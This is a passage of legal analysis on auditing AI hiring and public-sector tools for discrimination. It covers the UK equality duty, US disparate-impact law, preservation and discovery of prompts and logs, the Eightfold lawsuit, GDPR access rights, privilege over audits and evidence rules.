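British public bodies have an additional duty, called the public sector equality duty. Section 149 of the Equality Act requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty concerns how a body makes decisions, so a body can breach it without discriminating against anyone.

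The Court of Appeal applied the public sector equality duty to software in R (Bridges) v South Wales Police (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. There was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the force lost on this point because it had not done enough to find out whether the software's accuracy varied by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The court understood why, but held that the force could not meet its own duty by relying on the manufacturer.

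The same reasoning applies to a council that uses a language model to summarize social workers' notes. In Rickman's tests on care records, one model left out more of women's health problems than men's, and another did not. A council that picked a model without checking for this would be in much the same position as the police force. The council could show due regard by auditing the model's summaries for differences between men and women, using its own instructions and, with suitable safeguards, its own records.

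The timing of an audit matters as much as its results. Courts expect a public body to consider equality before, during and after making a decision. An audit completed after the contract is signed looks like a justification for a decision already made. The person approving the tool should have read the results beforehand, and minutes or a signed note can prove that they did.

The duty does not require a particular outcome, so a council could find a small difference, weigh it against faster assessments, add a human check and go ahead lawfully under section 149. A woman who received less care because of the summary could still bring a discrimination claim, and the council's compliance with the duty would not defeat it.

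### Proof of diligence, or proof of knowledge

An employer may reasonably worry that an audit it pays for will produce evidence against it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's memo makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

Under federal law alone, employers have some reason to worry that testing their tools could hurt them in court. Title VII does not require the tests, and diligence is not a defence to a disparate-impact claim, which does not depend on what the employer knew. A good audit helps the employer only indirectly, by supporting the argument that the tool is job-related or by showing that the employer adopted better alternatives when it found them. A bad result that the employer does not act on helps the applicant at every step of the claim,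 and may also support a claim of intentional discrimination.

If an employer doesn't test for a disparity, the applicants' lawyers can still obtain the logs and hire someone to run the same test. The employer will then see the result for the first time in an expert's report. In California, the lack of testing is itself relevant evidence. A British employer without test results may have no evidence to rebut an initial case, and a British public body may be in breach of its duty simply because it never checked.

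An employer that keeps the employment-gap line also gives a new group of applicants a possible claim with every round of hiring. In Lewis v. City of Chicago (2010), the Supreme Court held that an employer can commit a new violation each time it uses a practice with a disparate impact, even if the deadline for challenging the original decision to adopt the practice has passed.

Correcting an unequal outcome also carries some legal risk. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had scored well enough. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had passed, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, saying that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its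 purpose is to alter the racial balance.

That would be a serious problem for an employer that kept rewriting its prompt until the selection rates matched. The objection is weaker if the employer deletes a vague line that makes a model score the same résumé differently under different names, because the correction treats every applicant the same. The Court in Ricci also said that before an employer uses a test, it may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

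The safer course for the backend post is therefore to change the criteria for future applicants, for job-related reasons. If the employer reconsiders people it has already rejected, it should include everyone who fell just short under the old criteria, whatever their race. When the audit report arrives, before anyone has made a claim, the hiring manager should write down why the job needs any line that the employer keeps despite the disparity it causes.

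## Disclosure, privilege and admissibility of audit records

In the invented example, the employer rejected applicant A-0417 on 3 November 2026. Suppose the applicant writes on 1 December to complain that the screening tool discriminates against Black applicants. Unlike the applicant, the employer has an operating log showing which prompt produced the score and an audit file recording that the prompt put applicants with Black-sounding names at a disadvantage.

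### When the duty to keep records begins

In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. The letter of 1 December would almost certainly start that duty. The audit report of 30 October may have started it earlier if, say, a manager replied that claims were likely. An EEOC regulation also requires private employers to keep application forms and other hiring records for at least a year and, once an applicant files a charge, to keep everything relevant to it until the case ends.

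The employer therefore has to suspend the scheduled deletion of résumés, stop managers from overwriting the criteria and tell the vendor to keep its template. If the vendor deletes the template anyway, a court will ask whether the employer had control of it. Some federal courts define control as a legal right to obtain the text, and others as the practical ability to obtain it. A contract that entitles the employer to the vendor's prompts helps with auditing, but it makes it harder for the employer to blame the vendor for losing them.

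Model makers also hold records. In May 2025, in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not cover business customers whose contracts require OpenAI to store nothing. A hiring vendor with such a contract may hold the only copy of what its software sent to OpenAI.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits what a federal court can do when a party loses electronic records. The rule applies only if the party should have kept the records but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the records cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting a job applicant tell the jury about an employer's missing prompt. The court must find that the employer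 meant to deprive the applicant of the evidence before it can tell the jury to presume that the prompt was unfavourable, or decide the case against the employer.

A manager who overwrote the old criteria out of habit would probably not face those severe penalties. If the vendor's log still contains the old wording, there may be no penalty. A manager who did the same thing the day after the complaint would be in a much worse position.

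### What an American claimant can obtain

Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in discovery, as long as the request is proportionate to the case. The applicant could ask for the criteria, the assembled requests for the backend post, the model version, the change history and the audit file. A request for every prompt the vendor has ever written would probably fail. The plaintiffs in the humanities grants case found the ChatGPT prompt through discovery.

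The applicant can subpoena the vendor for its template even if the vendor is not a defendant. The vendor will probably object that the template is a trade secret. Federal law gives trade secrets no absolute protection from discovery, and judges usually deal with the objection through a protective order. The order might restrict the template to the applicant's lawyers and expert, ban its use outside the case and keep it out of the public file, so that the vendor's competitors and other applicants don't see it.

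The federal rule on document requests also lets a party "test, or sample" electronic information. An applicant's expert could cite this wording to request access to a test version of the tool and ask the vendor to switch off individual lines of its instructions. The vendor may object that this would cost too much or expose other customers. Limiting the test to a few thousand requests on invented résumés would address most of that objection.

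Logs also raise privacy problems because they contain other applicants' details. In January 2026 the judge in the OpenAI case upheld an order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Courts will evidently order parties to disclose very large numbers of AI logs, though an employment case about one job would need far fewer.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

Discovery is available only to people who have already sued. *Kistler v. Eightfold* tests whether applicants can see and correct their AI scores without alleging discrimination.

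Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the hiring-software company Eightfold AI in a California state court on 20 January 2026. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* brings claims under that act, the federal law governing credit bureaus and background-check companies, and under two California statutes. It alleges that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports the allegation that Eightfold compiles data scraped from online sources, including social media profiles, and sells ranking tools to large employers. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that Eightfold allegedly labels people "team player" or "introvert" before a human reads their applications.

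If Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, employers would need an applicant's permission before obtaining a report and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could dispute mistakes in the report.

Eightfold moved the case to federal court on 2 March, according to AI CERTs, a training company. In April, Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises Eightfold's argument that the Act does not cover software that analyses information consumers provide for employers' internal use. Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still treated the question as open on 1 October.

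Polenberg (2026), a business trial lawyer, sides with the company in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. Polenberg argues that the Act regulates whoever operates the reporting function, and that a company selling database software does not become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it. In Polenberg's view, courts should ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled what went into the system and how people used the results.

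Those are sensible questions, but they do not clearly favour Eightfold. A database company does not usually add information about the people in its customers' files, but according to the complaint, Eightfold does. The argument is a much better fit for a tool that reads only the résumé and follows the employer's own criteria.

Eightfold can also point to an older case from the same federal district, about a search LinkedIn once sold that showed an employer which of its contacts had worked alongside an applicant. Mintz (2015) notes that LinkedIn did not tell the applicant about the search. In an *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2015), the court rejected the claim that the results were consumer reports, partly because users had given LinkedIn their work histories to share them. That reasoning would be harder to apply to data a company scraped without the applicant's involvement.

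The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supported the plaintiffs' reading in a 2024 circular, which said that consumer-report law could cover hiring scores, but the bureau withdrew it in May 2025, according to FindLaw.

Even a complete victory for Kistler would be of limited use in a prompt audit. The Act gives people rights over information about themselves, so an applicant could correct a wrong employment date but would have no clear right to read an instruction such as "Prefer recent graduates". It also exempts agencies from including "risk scores or predictors" in the file they show a consumer, and the parties could dispute whether a match score is one.

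### Access rights in Europe

European applicants can ask for their data without suing. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to supply a copy of the personal data it holds about someone. The EU Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's paper are the candidate's personal data. By the same logic, the reply to A-0417 should include "Culture fit 4" and the sentence about collaborative working, but not the criteria, because they are not about any one person.

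If software alone makes a significant decision, the applicant is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment, the Court said that the company had to explain the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what a matched pair shows. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

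An employer may argue that a recruiter made the decision, but in this case the log records a review lasting 42 seconds. The argument is weak if the recruiter almost always confirms the tool's result, because the Court held in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system also has the right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if the software did not decide alone. But the high-risk rules for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027, and an employer could argue that nobody can use Article 86 against such a tool before then. The article also does not mention prompts, so an employer might comply by saying only that the tool scored the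 applicant below 60, mainly for lack of evidence of teamwork. That explanation could be wrong, since a model's stated reasons are unreliable.

Article 77 gives stronger powers to public authorities that enforce equality law. They can obtain documentation that the Act requires when they need it for their work. If the documentation does not settle whether somebody has broken discrimination law, they can ask the market regulator to organise a test of the system. For a rejected applicant with little money, persuading an equality body to use these powers may be more useful than getting an explanation from the employer.

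An employer's failure to explain its decisions can also help a claimant. In the Danfoss case of 1989, a company paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and then added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility. Employees could not tell how the company calculated the supplements, and women earned 6.85% less than men on average. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women show that their average pay is lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

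An applicant usually has no such average. Galina Meister did not have one, and she had no right to learn whom the company had hired. The Court told the German judges to weigh the company's refusal to disclose this together with other facts, including that it did not invite her to interview even though it did not dispute that her expertise matched the advertisement. The two cases suggest that a refusal to disclose the prompt counts most when the claimant also presents statistics, such as published selection rates or an equality body's test results.

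### Audits commissioned through lawyers

Many employers ask a law firm to commission the audit, hoping to keep the results confidential. In the US, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and can extend to an expert who helps the lawyer give it. Work-product protection covers material prepared because of expected litigation, though a court may order disclosure of factual material if the other side has a substantial need for it and no reasonable alternative.

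Neither covers the underlying facts. The Supreme Court held in Upjohn v. United States (1981) that a company's privilege protects what employees told its lawyers, but not the events they described. A recruiting prompt is a business instruction that existed before any lawyer read it, so emailing it to a lawyer does not make it privileged.

| Record | Does US law protect it? |
|---|---|
| Deployed prompts, settings and logs | Almost never |
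| A lawyer's memo on the legal risk | Normally |
| An audit report that the lawyer needed in order to advise | Often, if the employer kept it confidential |
| A routine audit that the employer would have run anyway | Probably not |
| An audit that a statute requires | Rarely |

Employers are most likely to misjudge privilege when an audit is routine. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's lawyers commissioned a report from a security company that already worked for the bank. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have obtained a similar one even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant. An employer that audits its prompts every quarter and sends the results to the recruitment team will have trouble claiming that it conducted the audits for litigation.

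An employer that claims work-product protection by saying it expected litigation when the audit began on 12 October has more or less admitted that its duty to preserve evidence had begun by then.

Several courts have ruled on whether parties must disclose prompts written to prepare a case. In Tremblay v. OpenAI (2024), authors' lawyers had tested ChatGPT before suing, and OpenAI wanted all their prompts and results, including those that didn't help their case. The district judge held that the prompts reflected the lawyers' thinking, and he or she protected the ones the complaint did not use. An auditor's ablations could get similar protection if a lawyer designed them.

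In United States v. Heppner (February 2026), a New York judge refused to protect documents that a fraud defendant had created with Anthropic's Claude and then sent to his lawyers. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that the defendant had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality under Anthropic's privacy policy, and that his lawyers had not asked him to use Claude. The judge said the result might have been different if they had. But in Warner v. Gilbarco the same month, a Michigan magistrate judge protected the ChatGPT work of a woman representing herself. The judge reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool rather than a person, so using it did not disclose her work to an opponent.

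These are trial-court decisions on different facts. A case in which a recruitment manager pastes the audit findings into a public chatbot and asks whether the company will lose in court would be much closer to Heppner.

English law gives narrower protection to work with outside experts. Legal advice privilege does not cover a lawyer's communications with an independent auditor, and litigation privilege applies only if adversarial proceedings are reasonably in contemplation and are the dominant reason for the work.

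An employer that uses an audit to defend itself loses the protection covering it, and cannot show a court the favorable parts of the report while withholding the rest. If the disclosure is intentional, a federal rule also removes protection from other material on the same subject that in fairness should be considered with it. So an employer that cites its matched-pair tests under California's testing factors should expect to produce the raw outputs, the abandoned rewrites and perhaps its lawyer's emails about them. It would do better to decide at the start which audit it may want to show a court, and to get legal advice about the result separately.

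### Getting the records into evidence

An employer's prompt is usually easy to admit as evidence against the employer. The hearsay rule restricts out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true, and an instruction such as "Prefer recent graduates" does not assert anything. Statements by the employer's staff are also generally admissible against the employer.

The applicant still has to authenticate the text, which means showing that it is genuine. The standard is low and requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the applicant says it is. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14), a qualified person can certify a copy of electronic data by a process of digital identification, and the rule's drafters had hashes in mind. If the hash of the stored criteria matches the one in the log, the applicant may not need a witness to testify about the copy.

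Rule 901(b)(9) allows computer output to be authenticated by evidence that the system "produces an accurate result". That wording mixes the question of whether the output is genuine with the question of whether it is right. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a committee memo of October 2025 criticised the rule for this but warned that repealing it could cause trouble for simple machine-generated evidence. In a hiring case, it helps to keep the two questions apart, because the log can prove that the tool gave applicant A-0417 a score of 58 without proving that the score was right.

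Test results need a witness who can explain them. Rule 702 requires an expert to use sufficient facts and reliable methods, and to apply those methods reliably to the case. The other side will check whether the analysis plan was fixed in advance, whether repeated runs of the same pair were counted as new pairs, and whether the test version differed from the real product.

An employer that wants to use its own audit as evidence faces the hearsay rule, since the report is an out-of-court statement in its favour. The exception for routine business records may not cover a one-off report written with a lawsuit in mind, so the auditor will probably have to testify.

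Correcting the prompt carries less legal risk than many employers fear, because Rule 407 stops an applicant from using a later fix to prove that the employer was at fault. The change to criteria 8 came a week after A-0417's rejection, so the rule may well cover it, but the applicant can still offer it as evidence if the employer claims that better wording was not feasible. The rule may not cover the audit finding of 30 October, because it does not necessarily extend to the investigation behind a fix and because the finding came before the rejection.

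If the model maker has retired the model, the experts have to base their arguments on the stored outputs. A complete set of responses, with the code, settings and model version, should still be admissible, but a judge may give little weight to a summary without these records. The duty to preserve does not oblige an employer to run new tests, so an applicant who learns that the model maker will withdraw the model should ask the court for testing before then.

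Federal rule-makers have considered a special rule for AI evidence. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives the first published text, which would have applied the expert-witness standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided on 7 May not to advance that version. The committee's redraft covers only artificial intelligence and requires notice to the other side. It also ordinarily requires an expert, though "convincing validation tests" could exceptionally take the expert's place. Under its draft note, judges would consider what records a system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access.

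In May 2026, the Bloomberg Law analysis *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission from LCJ, a group representing companies and defence lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

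The delay matters little for most prompt audits, because Rule 702 already covers an expert who uses AI. The new rule would matter if an employer offered the tool's score, without an expert, to prove that the applicant was weak. British employment tribunals are not bound by formal rules of admissibility, so the same arguments would mostly affect how much weight they give the evidence.

### Does liability discourage auditing?

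If a claimant can obtain prompts, logs and most test results, an employer may have a financial incentive not to test. Suppose proof of a gap would cost $2 million in claims from past applicants, and there is a 2% chance that somebody proves it without an audit. The expected cost is $40,000. If an audit raises that chance to 10%, the expected cost rises to $200,000. Deleting the faulty line from the prompt prevents future claims but not claims over past rejections, so on these invented figures the audit saves money only if it avoids more than $160,000 in later costs, before counting the cost of the audit itself.

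The argument for avoiding an audit fails before a tool goes live, because there are no past rejections and an audit can only reduce the employer's exposure. It also fails where claimants are likely to find the gap in outcomes anyway. Federal retreat has made that less likely, but Mills reports that attorneys general from 14 states said in joint guidance in September 2026 that liability for unequal outcomes remains enforceable. The incentive to avoid testing is strongest for a tool already in use whose prompt outsiders cannot see.

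Some US courts once recognised a privilege that protected a company's critical analysis of itself from disclosure, but most have refused to. Lending law has had a narrower privilege since 1996, when Congress let lenders keep the results of voluntary self-tests confidential if they take appropriate corrective action when a test finds a likely violation. The test must create new information that the loan files do not contain, so matched-pair tests qualify but a recalculation of approval rates does not. A lender that cites the results in its defence loses the privilege.

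Title VII has no equivalent. A similar rule for hiring would remove much of the incentive to avoid testing, but it would also keep people the tool had already rejected from seeing the best evidence. The requirement to correct the problem is therefore essential and should include reconsidering those applicants.

A safe harbour protects the employer while letting claimants see more of the audit records. Massachusetts gives employers a defence to pay-discrimination claims if they have made a good-faith evaluation of their pay within the previous three years and reasonable progress in closing any gaps. The evaluation must be reasonable in detail and scope. The Texas AI law likewise protects a company that discovers a violation through its own testing, but only against claims the attorney general brings under that law. Employers may, however, buy the cheapest audit that qualifies. A safe harbour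 for hiring would have to require audits to test the deployed prompt at the real cut-off, with enough pairs to detect a gap worth worrying about. Otherwise, an employer could qualify with an audit of 100 pairs that misses a serious gap.

In principle, compulsory audits stop companies from avoiding finding out whether their systems discriminate. Colorado dropped its plan to require impact assessments, but New York City's audit law is in force. *Null Compliance* found audits posted by only 18 of the 391 employers it checked. Fear of liability could explain some of the low number, since the law makes employers publish figures that a claimant can use. But the law also left employers to decide whether their tools were covered, and the city rarely checked, so the number is not good evidence of how much liability deters them.
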